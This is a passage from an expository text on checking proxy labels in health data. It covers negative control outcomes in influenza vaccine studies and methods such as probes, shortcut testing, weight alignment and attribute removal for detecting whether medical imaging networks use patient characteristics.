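Care-seeking confounds the relationship between screening and recorded strokes here. It also distorts the measurement of both inputs and outcomes. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) describe imperfect measurement of both as characteristic of health data, and warn that algorithms can therefore reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

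A tester who suspects that care-seeking explains the link between screening and stroke could use death as the second outcome. A death is much harder to overlook than a stroke, so whether it is recorded depends less on how often the patient sees a doctor. Seeing doctors often can increase a patient's recorded strokes without increasing the risk of death. If care-seeking explains the link, screening should not predict a higher risk of death.

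But an input that actually raises the risk of stroke, such as a history of heart disease, could also fail to predict death in the same records. Discarding every input that fails this test might remove a true cause along with the artefacts.

Several things could hide a real risk factor in this way. Strokes cause only some deaths, so an input can matter for stroke but have little effect on overall mortality. Patients with known heart disease may go to hospital sooner, or with milder complaints, and doctors may watch them more closely, as the Pittsburgh doctors suspected with asthma. Care-seeking can influence deaths too. People who accept cancer screening may look after their health in other ways, which could make screening appear to prevent deaths from unrelated causes.

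An input that predicts recorded strokes but not deaths is worth investigating, but researchers still need medical knowledge to interpret the difference. They can remove some of the ambiguity by choosing an outcome that the suspect factor cannot affect, a condition that heart disease and death do not meet.

### The second outcome is also a proxy

The same difficulty applies to the chronic illnesses in the cost study. An illness enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so a count of diagnoses also depends on access to care. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied strokes in Florida. A stroke that doctors missed can often be identified afterwards. Doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

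This objection changes the size of the cost study's result more than its direction, because underdiagnosis of Black patients makes the cost score look fairer than it is. Suppose doctors record 80% of illnesses among Black patients and 90% among White patients. The 4.8 recorded illnesses for Black patients would then correspond to 6.0 real ones, and the 3.8 for White patients to about 4.2, so the true gap would be 42% instead of 26.3%.

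The correction would go the other way if doctors looked harder for illness in Black patients with high scores, who had more contact with emergency departments. The blood tests make that explanation less likely, because more frequent diagnosis could lengthen a patient's list of illnesses but would not raise their blood sugar. Test results still exist only for patients who were tested, so using them reduces the dependence on access to care but does not remove it.

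Underdiagnosis is a more serious problem for the remedy. A model trained on recorded illness would underestimate the needs of anyone whose illnesses doctors tend to miss. The test at equal scores might not reveal this error, because it would rely on the same records. The 26.7% share of Black patients under the illness label may therefore still be too low.

A better check uses later events to find illness that the original records missed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict which patients would test positive, then looked at high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Many of those patients later suffered serious harm, so a missing diagnosis did not mean a patient was healthy. The study also compared hospital shifts on which doctors tested more or fewer patients. Since patients don't choose a shift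 by how readily its doctors order tests, this comparison gives better evidence than comparing tested patients with untested ones.

Two studies from 2026 examine how to check a proxy when the true outcome is expensive to measure. Both concern labels produced by AI, and neither uses medical data. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) considers an organisation that uses a language model to score several ways of running a service. It proves that, if the scores can be biased towards some options, no procedure that uses the scores alone can reliably distinguish the best option from one that the model overrates. In a simulation, choosing by score alone never found the best option. Adding human checks on some cases solved the problem, and directing those checks to the most useful cases cost about 10% less than checking at a fixed rate.

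If the checkers choose cases by their scores and then simply average what they find, the answer can still be biased. The same problem can arise in medicine, because doctors order diagnostic tests for patients they already suspect of being ill.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows why checking only the flagged cases can be misleading. An AI model labelled job postings for a feature, and about 95% of the postings it flagged had that feature. But an estimate based on those labels was almost 40% too low because the model missed many true cases. The study's audit therefore samples both flagged and unflagged postings, across the full range of how likely they are to be flagged. In its application, 350 postings were enough to tell which kind of error was responsible.

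A hospital could do the same by examining a random sample of patients at each level of the risk score, including those with no recorded illness. This would give an estimate of Y that did not depend on who had sought care, if patients in every group agreed to take part. The job-postings audit was easier because anyone could read a posting and see whether the label was correct. For a care programme, the hospital would first have to decide what the examination should measure.

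## Outcomes that should show no effect: negative controls

Death was a poor check on the stroke model because heart disease can cause deaths as well as strokes. Epidemiologists use a stricter check called a negative control outcome, which the factor under study cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. If the factor still predicts that outcome, the prediction must come from something other than the factor's effect.

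Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology with a 2010 paper, *Negative controls: a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies*. They took the idea from the laboratory, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*. Experimenters often repeat a test without its key ingredient, and if they still see a reaction, the ingredient did not cause it.

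### The two conditions

Suppose researchers want to know whether influenza vaccination (the exposure, A) prevents deaths during the influenza season (the outcome, Y). Frailty is a likely confounder, U, because frail people may be less likely to get the vaccine and are more likely to die, but nobody has measured it. The researchers pick a control outcome, N, such as death in the weeks before influenza arrives. N has to meet two conditions:

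1. A does not affect N, directly or through other variables.
2. The causes that confound A with Y also act on N.

If the first condition holds and frailty is the only confounder, equally frail people have the same chance of N with or without the vaccine. The risk of N in each group then depends only on how many frail people it contains:

P(N | A = a) = Σ_u P(N | U = u) × P(U = u | A = a)

A appears only in the last term, so if vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in N, they must also differ in U. Suppose 5% of frail people and 1% of others die before influenza season starts. Among 1,000 vaccinated people, 100 are frail, which gives 5 + 9 = 14 deaths. Among 1,000 unvaccinated people, 300 are frail, which gives 15 + 7 = 22 deaths. The vaccinated group has 36% fewer deaths, even though there was no influenza yet for the vaccine to prevent.

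The second condition connects this result to Y. Frailty also raises the risk of death during the season, so a comparison of deaths in that period would favour the vaccine too. But the size of the bias can differ, because frailty may matter more for one outcome than for the other.

### Influenza vaccine before the influenza season

For decades, most evidence that influenza vaccine protects older people came from medical records. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* (Hottes, Skowronski and colleagues, 2011) reports that only three randomised trials had tested the standard inactivated vaccine in this age group, and none measured protection against serious outcomes. The studies based on records suggested that the vaccine halved winter deaths from all causes. That was hard to believe, because influenza had never accounted for more than 10% of the extra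 deaths in winter.

In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2006) tested the explanation that healthier people were getting the vaccine. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. The table gives relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value below 1 means vaccinated people had the lower risk.

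| Outcome | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine appeared to work best when influenza was not circulating. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the bias was large enough to explain the whole association during influenza season.

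A rough calculation supports them. If the bias faded steadily, its size during the season should lie about midway between the values before and after. The geometric means of those values are 0.54 for deaths and 0.83 for pneumonia, very close to the 0.56 and 0.82 observed. The vaccine could still have prevented a good deal of influenza while changing total deaths too little to detect behind a bias of this size.

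Jackson and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, adjusting for the diagnoses in people's records, but the relative risks moved further from 1 in every period, including the one before the season. Without the results from that period, the adjusted figures could have been mistaken for better evidence of protection. Later studies examined patients' charts in detail for signs of frailty, and adjusting for those signs greatly reduced the apparent benefit.

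Hottes and colleagues also found the strongest apparent protection before the season, in a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, over six seasons. They compared people who had the vaccine three years running with people who had it in none of those years. The odds ratio for respiratory admissions was 0.60 before the season and 0.77 during it, and for deaths it was 0.58 and 0.71. The pre-season admissions were in September, before the vaccination campaign began, so a later vaccine could not have prevented them. An admission in September may have led some people to miss the vaccine in October, but that would also bias the comparison.

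The Manitoba records also contained a clue to the confounder. People who skipped the vaccine after having it in both previous years had 2.45 times the odds of dying before the season as those who never had it. A sudden decline in health would explain both the missed vaccine and the deaths, but it would not appear in a list of old diagnoses. None of the team's statistical adjustments removed the bias.

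The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, studied roughly a million Finns aged 65 to 100 in each season from 2012/13 to 2019/20. Their control outcome was hospital care for acute respiratory infections from July to September, when influenza hardly circulates. Before adjustment, people vaccinated in the preceding season had a higher rate of these infections in all seven summers, with hazard ratios from 1.08 to 1.40. The vaccinated people were frailer, so the unadjusted comparison tended to make the vaccine look worse than it was.

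Baum and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex, previous vaccination, nights in hospital and chronic illness. The summer ratios fell to between 1.00 and 1.08, and in five of the seven summers the confidence interval included 1. With the same adjustments, the vaccine reduced laboratory-confirmed influenza by 16% to 48%, depending on the season. The remaining bias was probably small. If the ratio of 1.08 in summer 2013 also applied to the season before it, that season's estimated protection would rise from 31% to about 36%.

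The team also ranked 655 sets of adjustments by how close they brought the summer ratios to 1. Only 18 did better than the original set, and only slightly. If the researchers had chosen their adjustments from this ranking, the summer infections would no longer have been an independent check. Illness likewise stopped being an independent check on the care-programme score once it became part of the target.

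### When the conditions fail

If A does affect N, the control can falsely indicate confounding. For example, an influenza vaccine may prevent some injuries, a seemingly safe control outcome, because influenza can leave an older person weak enough to fall. Suppose researchers assign the vaccine at random, which removes confounding, and it halves influenza cases. If a third of injuries in the unvaccinated group result from influenza, vaccinated people would have a sixth fewer injuries, a relative risk of 0.83.

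Influenza is unlikely to cause a third of all injuries, so a false alarm of this kind would probably be smaller. It also could not explain the differences before the season, when there was no influenza for the vaccine to prevent. The Finnish summers meet the first condition better, but not perfectly, because laboratories still found occasional cases of influenza.

If N does not pick up the confounder, finding no effect on N is falsely reassuring. Several early vaccine studies found little apparent protection in summer, and researchers took this as a sign that their winter estimates were sound. In the table's pneumonia figures, however, the relative risk was 0.72 before the season and 0.95 after it, and the confidence interval for the later estimate included 1. A researcher who checked only the period after the season would have found no clear bias. One likely reason for the difference is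 that many of the frailest unvaccinated people had died by the end of the season, which left the two groups more alike.

Baum and colleagues recognised that their summer control had this weakness. They checked whether the hazard ratio for respiratory admissions changed during each season, and in most seasons it stayed constant. This makes a fading bias less likely in Finland.

A control can also detect a bias other than the one researchers had in mind. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* (Rudan, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2024) describes COVID-19 vaccine studies that compared each person's health before and after vaccination. In one, researchers used coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, as a control outcome. They found no increase in risk after vaccination, but a lower risk on the day itself. A vaccine can't prevent coeliac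 disease within hours, so a more plausible explanation is that people rarely get vaccinated on a day when they need medical care for something else. Permanent differences between people, such as chronic frailty, could not produce this result, because each person was compared only with themselves.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out in N but not in Y. A small association with N may also accompany a large bias in Y if the confounder affects Y much more strongly. A null result from a small study is even weaker evidence against confounding. Baum and colleagues considered residual confounding unlikely when the confidence interval included 1. This rule is reasonable for a study of a million people but would be too lenient for one of a few hundred, because a wide interval is more likely to include 1.

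Researchers rarely defend the second condition, that the control shares the bias of the main comparison, even though no test can confirm it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% (about eight papers) gave a reason for assuming the bias was shared, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address.

### Correcting bias with a pair of controls

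A single control outcome shows that there is a bias, but not how large it is for Y. A second control can supply the missing scale. A negative control exposure, W, shares the confounder with the main exposure but does not affect the outcome. In the simplest version, W does not affect N either, and the relationships are linear:

Y = βA + γU + noise
N = δU + noise

The aim is to find β, the effect of the exposure, without measuring U. Researchers fit two regressions, one predicting Y from A and W and one predicting N from A and W. Write b_YA for the coefficient on A in the regression for Y, and so on. Then:

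β = b_YA − b_NA × (b_YW / b_NW)

W has no effect on either outcome, so both of its coefficients reflect only the confounder U. Their ratio measures how much more strongly U acts on Y than on N, so multiplying the bias in N by that ratio gives the bias in Y.

For instance, let Y be days in hospital with respiratory illness during the influenza season, N the same measure before the season, and W whether someone had an eye test last year. Frail people may skip both vaccines and eye tests, but an eye test does not prevent respiratory illness. Suppose vaccinated people spend 100 fewer days in hospital per 1,000 people during the season and 60 fewer before it, while people who had an eye test spend 30 fewer during the season and 20 fewer before it. Frailty therefore has 30 / 20 = 1.5 times as large an effect during the season as before it. It accounts for 60 × 1.5 = 90 of the 100 days, and the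 vaccine accounts for the other 10.

Besides two valid controls, the correction needs W to still predict frailty after the researchers account for vaccination. Otherwise, they will be dividing by a number close to zero. The ratio must also capture all the confounding. If frailty and poverty affect N and Y in different proportions, one ratio cannot correct for both. More general versions replace the straight lines with other functions, but they still assume that some transformation of N reproduces the confounding in Y at every level of A. Bots and colleagues also cite a simulation in which correction with control exposures was unreliable when the exposure or the control was measured with error.

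One control outcome can be enough under stronger assumptions. If the vaccine changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, θ, then subtracting θ from each vaccinated person's outcome gives the outcome they would have had without the vaccine. Researchers look for the θ that makes the control outcome unrelated to vaccination among people with the same untreated outcome. This works only if the untreated outcome captures all the confounding between vaccination and the control outcome. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that, in their example, the error is proportional to the variance of the vaccine's effect between people.

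### Predicting beer and beans from knee X-rays

Likewise, if a predictive model can predict something that its input should not reveal, it must be using an indirect clue. Hill, Koback and Schilling tested for this in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* reports that the collection contained more than 25,000 images. The researchers trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer.

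The paper, as quoted in Medical Independent (2025), reports an AUC of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers attributed such predictions to confounding variables, including differences in X-ray equipment. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the problem went beyond clues about race or gender, and that the network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

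In an invented example, two clinics with different X-ray machines each examine 1,000 patients, and 63% of patients at the first clinic avoid refried beans, compared with 37% at the second. A network that predicted this using only the X-ray machine would have an AUC of 0.63. To reach the reported AUC of 0.73 for beer, the clinics would have to differ by 73% to 27%. Differences that large seem unlikely, so a real network would probably need to combine several clues, such as the machine, the year and the patient's sex.

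Some of those clues may come from the patient's body. Men and women tend to have knees of different sizes and may drink different amounts of beer. Heavy drinking might also change body weight, which could affect the joint. The first condition is therefore stricter for an image than for a vaccine, because the knee and the diet must not affect each other. Eating refried beans comes closer to meeting that condition than drinking beer does.

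If the AUC on new patients is reliably above 0.5, the images contain information associated with diet. When diet itself leaves no visible trace, that information must come from something else, such as the clinic or the patient's sex. A researcher can learn this without identifying the source, so negative controls relax the third premise of the argument for extra targets, which requires someone to have identified and measured the variable that separates the competing rules. The researcher needs only an outcome associated with that variable, even if the variable is unknown.

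The result does not show that a network trained to diagnose arthritis relies on the same information. The bean network may have learned to recognise clinics because this helped it predict beans, but a diagnostic network has a different target and may learn a different representation. Recognising the clinic could improve the diagnosis if arthritis rates differ between clinics, but would not by itself do so if the rates were equal. Only a test of the diagnostic network can show whether it uses the clinic.

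The diet labels could contribute to such a test. Among patients with equally severe arthritis, researchers could compare the diagnostic scores of those who avoid beans with the scores of those who do not. A difference would show that the scores vary with something associated with diet other than the severity of the disease. This might be the clinic, age or sex, and researchers would need more labels to tell which. If there were no difference, the network could still be using the clinic, because diet may be too weakly related to the clinic for the comparison to reveal it.

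## What a model encodes and what it uses

The bean experiment left open whether a network trained to diagnose arthritis relies on the clinic. Researchers could use a probe to look for the clinic in that network, and if the probe could identify it, the network would encode it. Under the fourth premise of the argument for extra targets, the readout is also evidence of what the main output depends on. That inference can fail because the probe may owe its accuracy to its own training, or because the main head may not use information that the representation holds.

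### What a probe learns on its own

A linear probe turns a representation h into a probability for each possible label:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only the weights A and the constants b. Softmax rescales the results so they add up to 1. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the output, so it can compute features that h does not contain in a simple form.

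Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this extra computation. They fitted probes to ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave the same kinds of probe a control task, which assigned each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were unrelated to grammar, a probe had to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

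| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was almost as good at arbitrary labels as at real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Even a selective probe needs a baseline, because a linear probe still reached 96.3% on parts of speech when Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context-reading layers with untrained ones.

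*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity on the grounds that the control task is unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, but other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that high control accuracy may come partly from the representation, if it makes each word easy to identify.

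A control is more useful when it reproduces the specific clue a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the researchers fitted control probes to labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another. A radiology team could similarly shuffle patients' race labels within each hospital to see how much of a race probe's accuracy comes from recognising the hospital.

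Memorisation is less of a danger with X-rays than with words. The same words recur in training and test texts, but a researcher can keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. A probe that has only memorised its training patients will then do no better than chance on new ones.

### Reading patients' characteristics from X-rays

Neural networks can predict a lot about a patient from a chest X-ray. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict personal characteristics of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more, and 0.72 for being 63 or older. On two much larger public collections, the AUC was at least 0.90 for age and rounded to 1.00 for sex.

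Self-reported race was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.66. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, got AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. They suggest that the earlier team's training method may explain the difference. Sample size probably also matters, since that team trained on only about 75 Black patients, while one of the collections in the later study had nearly 9,000.

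Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues looked for an indirect clue. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, made little difference, and the team could not find the feature responsible.

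For other attributes, an indirect clue may fully explain the prediction, so a readout named after one variable may be measuring another. Jabbour and colleagues could predict whether a patient had Medicaid insurance with an AUC of 0.70, but the patient's age alone did equally well. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound less accurately than age and sex, apparently through known confounders.

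As with the bean network, these results show what an image contains but not what a diagnostic network uses. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether any diagnostic model used race, but they conclude from their own results and earlier reports of unequal accuracy that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

Probing a diagnostic network comes closer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* froze networks trained to detect disease in X-rays, eye images and skin images, and found substantial information about age, race and sex in their representations. This doesn't show whether the main head uses that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say it is unclear how to establish that a model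 uses such information.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the disease head uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, the first recording how the lung looks and the second recording the patient's sex. A disease head with weights (1, 0) uses only the first number, and a probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. The probe could predict sex perfectly even though sex has no effect on the diagnosis. If the disease head's weights were (1, 0.5), the probe would be just as accurate, but sex would affect the diagnosis.

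Whether a head gives weight to an attribute depends heavily on whether doing so improves its predictions during training. Jabbour and colleagues built training sets in which an attribute correlated perfectly with the diagnosis, then tested the networks on patients for whom the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained without the correlation. For pneumonia in the two public collections, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. The experiment shows that networks can use the attributes they encode, but real data rarely contain a perfect correlation, so it doesn't show how much networks do this in practice.

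### Shortcut testing

Researchers can test whether a network uses an attribute by changing how strongly the network encodes it and checking whether the main predictions also change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this with an extra head in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Their main example was a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH chest X-rays, with age as the attribute.

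During training, the encoder received a combined signal:

encoder gradient = g_effusion + α g_age

Each g is the direction of change that the corresponding head's error calls for. A positive α makes the encoder represent age more clearly. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. A negative α reverses the age signal, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes age harder to predict. The test then goes as follows:

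1. Train a network with a chosen α.
2. Freeze its encoder and fit a fresh linear probe for age. The probe's average error in years measures how much age information remains.
3. Measure how much the accuracy of the effusion predictions varies with age.
4. Repeat for 25 values of α, from strongly positive to strongly negative, with five random seeds each. This gives 125 networks.
5. Calculate the rank correlation, ρ, between the age error and the unfairness across those networks.

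For step 3, Brown and colleagues fitted one curve to show how the chance of a correct detection changes with age among patients with effusion, and another to show how the chance of a false alarm changes with age among patients without it. Their unfairness measure, called separation, averages the steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign. A separation of 0.01 means a difference of about 10.5% per decade of age, since e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105. Ordinary networks for effusion and two other X-ray labels scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

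The ordinary effusion network also encoded some age information. A probe predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained only on age. The extra head let the researchers vary this error across most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

They also ran the test on altered training data, where they knew roughly what the test should find. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than the rest. By dropping selected patients, they created a biased set with an 11-year gap and a balanced set with no gap. In two further experiments, they studied race in the detection of an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and age in the diagnosis of acne.

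| Main target | Attribute | Training data | ρ if encoding brings unfairness | Measured ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age | Original | Negative | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion | Age | Biased | Negative | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion | Age | Balanced | Negative | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | Original | Positive | 0.469 (p < 0.001) |
| Acne | Age | Original | Negative | −0.177 (p = 0.075) |

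The expected sign of ρ depends on how the probe is scored. For age, the score is an error, so a higher value means the network encodes less about age. If encoding age makes the network unfair, unfairness should fall as the error rises, which gives a negative ρ. For race, the score is an AUC, so a higher value means more encoding, and the same relationship gives a positive ρ. The −0.668 for age and the 0.469 for race therefore both point to a shortcut.

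The effusion results show the pattern a working test should produce, with a strong correlation on the biased data and none detected on the balanced data. They also provide the clearest evidence against treating a probe as a measure of use. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which age could be read about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data, a difference that the age readout could not have revealed.

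The acne result is less secure. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its accuracy varied widely with age. Brown and colleagues still concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, because changing the encoding did not reliably change the unfairness. Accuracy may vary with age for other reasons, such as acne looking different in older people or the training set containing too few older patients with it. But the acne correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. With 500 networks, a correlation of −0.177 would have been highly significant.

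A rank correlation also measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. If stronger age encoding always made a network less fair, ρ would be close to −1 even if the effect were very small. Brown and colleagues say the test detects whether a shortcut is present in a training setup but does not measure its strength. The correlation describes a family of 125 networks, not the single network a hospital might install.

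The experiment uses the extra head only to change the encoder, which is normally an unwanted side effect because it alters the model under study. A separate probe takes the measurement. Reversing the age signal can also damage features that the network needs to detect effusion, and a worse detector may look fairer because it performs worse for everyone. To limit this problem, the researchers excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8.

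### When using age counts as a shortcut

Age raises the risk of many diseases, so a network that uses age may be making better predictions. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of a sensitive attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

This definition differs from the one used so far, in which a shortcut is a rule that fails when an incidental correlation breaks. A network could rely on a real biological link with age and still meet the new definition, for example by giving age so much weight that it misses visible signs of disease in young patients. A rule based on chest drains that worked equally badly for every age group would not meet it, because the rule would not change fairness by age.

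The correlation tests only the fairness half of the definition. On the original effusion data, networks that encoded less age were slightly fairer but slightly less accurate, so whether using age was a shortcut depends on how much accuracy the user would give up. The cardiomegaly result is easier to interpret because some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

### Comparing the weights of two heads

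Training 125 networks takes a lot of compute and doesn't help someone who has only one finished model. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a less compute-intensive check that compares the main head with a probe for the suspected shortcut. Both are linear, so each has a list of weights for every class. If a list from one points in a similar direction to a list from the other, the head and the probe respond to similar features.

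The method first finds the directions in which the representations of the training images vary most, keeping at least 50 and enough to cover 99% of the variance. It expresses both sets of weights in those directions, which gives w for a class of the main task and v for a class of the attribute, and then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal). In the two-number example above, a disease head of (1, 0) and a sex probe of (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If the disease head is (1, 0.5) instead, the cosine is 0.45.

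The researchers tested the idea on ultrasound images of fetuses. A network learned to recognise whether an image showed the head, abdomen, femur or thorax, with 95.8% accuracy. A probe on its frozen representation could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 0.914, yet the weights for body part and the weights for scanner were nearly orthogonal. They were also nearly orthogonal in a network trained on both tasks at once, where the scanner could be identified almost perfectly (AUC 0.997).

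To check that the cosine would reveal a shortcut, the team created a biased training set in which, for instance, 700 of the 1,000 femur images came from one scanner model and 700 of the 1,000 head images came from another. The alignment between body part and scanner rose, especially in the network trained on both tasks. It stayed near zero in a balanced set with 300 images for each combination.

However, the alignment found in this check has two possible explanations. In the biased set, scanner and body part each help to identify the other, so a scanner probe could partly learn to recognise femurs. It would then align with the femur weights even if the main head didn't use scanner information. The paper acknowledges that alignment has no direction, so it can't show which explanation is right. Testing the network on images where scanner and body part were unrelated, as Jabbour and colleagues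 did with sex and heart failure, would distinguish the two.

The paper then examines SA-SonoNet, an existing model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its predictions aligned moderately with cervical length, which doctors use to assess the risk, and only weakly with the scanner model. The researchers take this as evidence that the model relies on clinical signs rather than the equipment. But its predictions also aligned moderately with pixel spacing, the physical size that each pixel represents. Pixel spacing depends on how the image was taken, and the model receives it as an input, so its influence probably needs further study if equipment effects are a concern.

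The birth-weight probe's weights aligned most closely with the preterm prediction, but the probe was poor, with an AUC of 0.61, and the researchers dismiss the alignment as meaningless. A cosine compares only directions, so it has to be read together with the probe's accuracy. SA-SonoNet's last step averages 252 numbers and has no learned weights, so the researchers represented the main head by a list of 252 ones.

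Even when the cosine is near zero, the main head's output can correlate strongly with the scanner probe's. Suppose the representation varies in two independent directions, with a variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. A main head with weights (1, 1) and a scanner probe with weights (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both outputs mostly follow the first direction, so their correlation is 0.8. The main scores would then differ considerably between scanners. The cosine is still zero because the formula gives every direction it keeps the same importance.

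The method also covers only the last linear layer. An encoder might combine the appearance of a lung and the presence of a chest drain into one "collapsed lung" feature, and also record the drain separately. A drain probe could rely on the separate record while the main head used the combined feature. Their weights might show little alignment, even though removing the drain from the image would change the diagnosis.

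### Removing an attribute from the representation

A more direct test deletes the attribute from the representation and measures what the main task loses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this on a much larger scale than the earlier studies. They used 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital, 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six frozen encoders. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicted the representation X from the attribute, and subtracted its predictions to get a cleaned version X′. They then trained a new disease head on X′ and compared the results:

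dependence = AUC(X) − AUC(X′)

The disease prediction depended little on the attributes that were easiest to read. A probe could identify sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. For race, the probe's AUC was 0.83, and removal lowered the disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either, with a probe AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease AUC the most, by 0.018.

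The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patients' records explained about half the variation in dependence. Adding the probe's accuracy explained less than one percentage point more. A hospital deciding which attributes to investigate first would learn more from its own patient records than from probes. Relying on the records alone could mislead it, though, because age and acne were strongly associated in the acne experiment but the test found no clear shortcut.

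A model can depend little on race and still perform unequally across racial groups. The disease AUC differed by 0.071 on average between the best- and worst-served racial groups, and removing race from the representation reduced that gap only to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group, along with the uncertainty of estimates for small groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* concludes, by contrast, that encoding such attributes leads to unfairness. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the networks in that paper learned their representations from the disease labels, while Kim and colleagues froze general-purpose encoders and trained only new heads.

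The deletion was also incomplete, since an MLP probe could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 afterward. The results therefore apply only to what a linear head can use. Retraining the head also makes them harder to interpret. If a representation contains two equally good predictors of a disease, the original head may use both, but a new head can perform almost as well with either one. Deleting one predictor would then barely reduce performance, even though the original head had relied on it.

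### When detectors disagree

Each method has blind spots, so an auditor might run many of them and count how many flag a shortcut. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, built a toolkit for this and compared 13 detectors on frozen representations of 2,000 CheXpert chest X-rays. They looked for sex, age and race in the representations from seven encoders.

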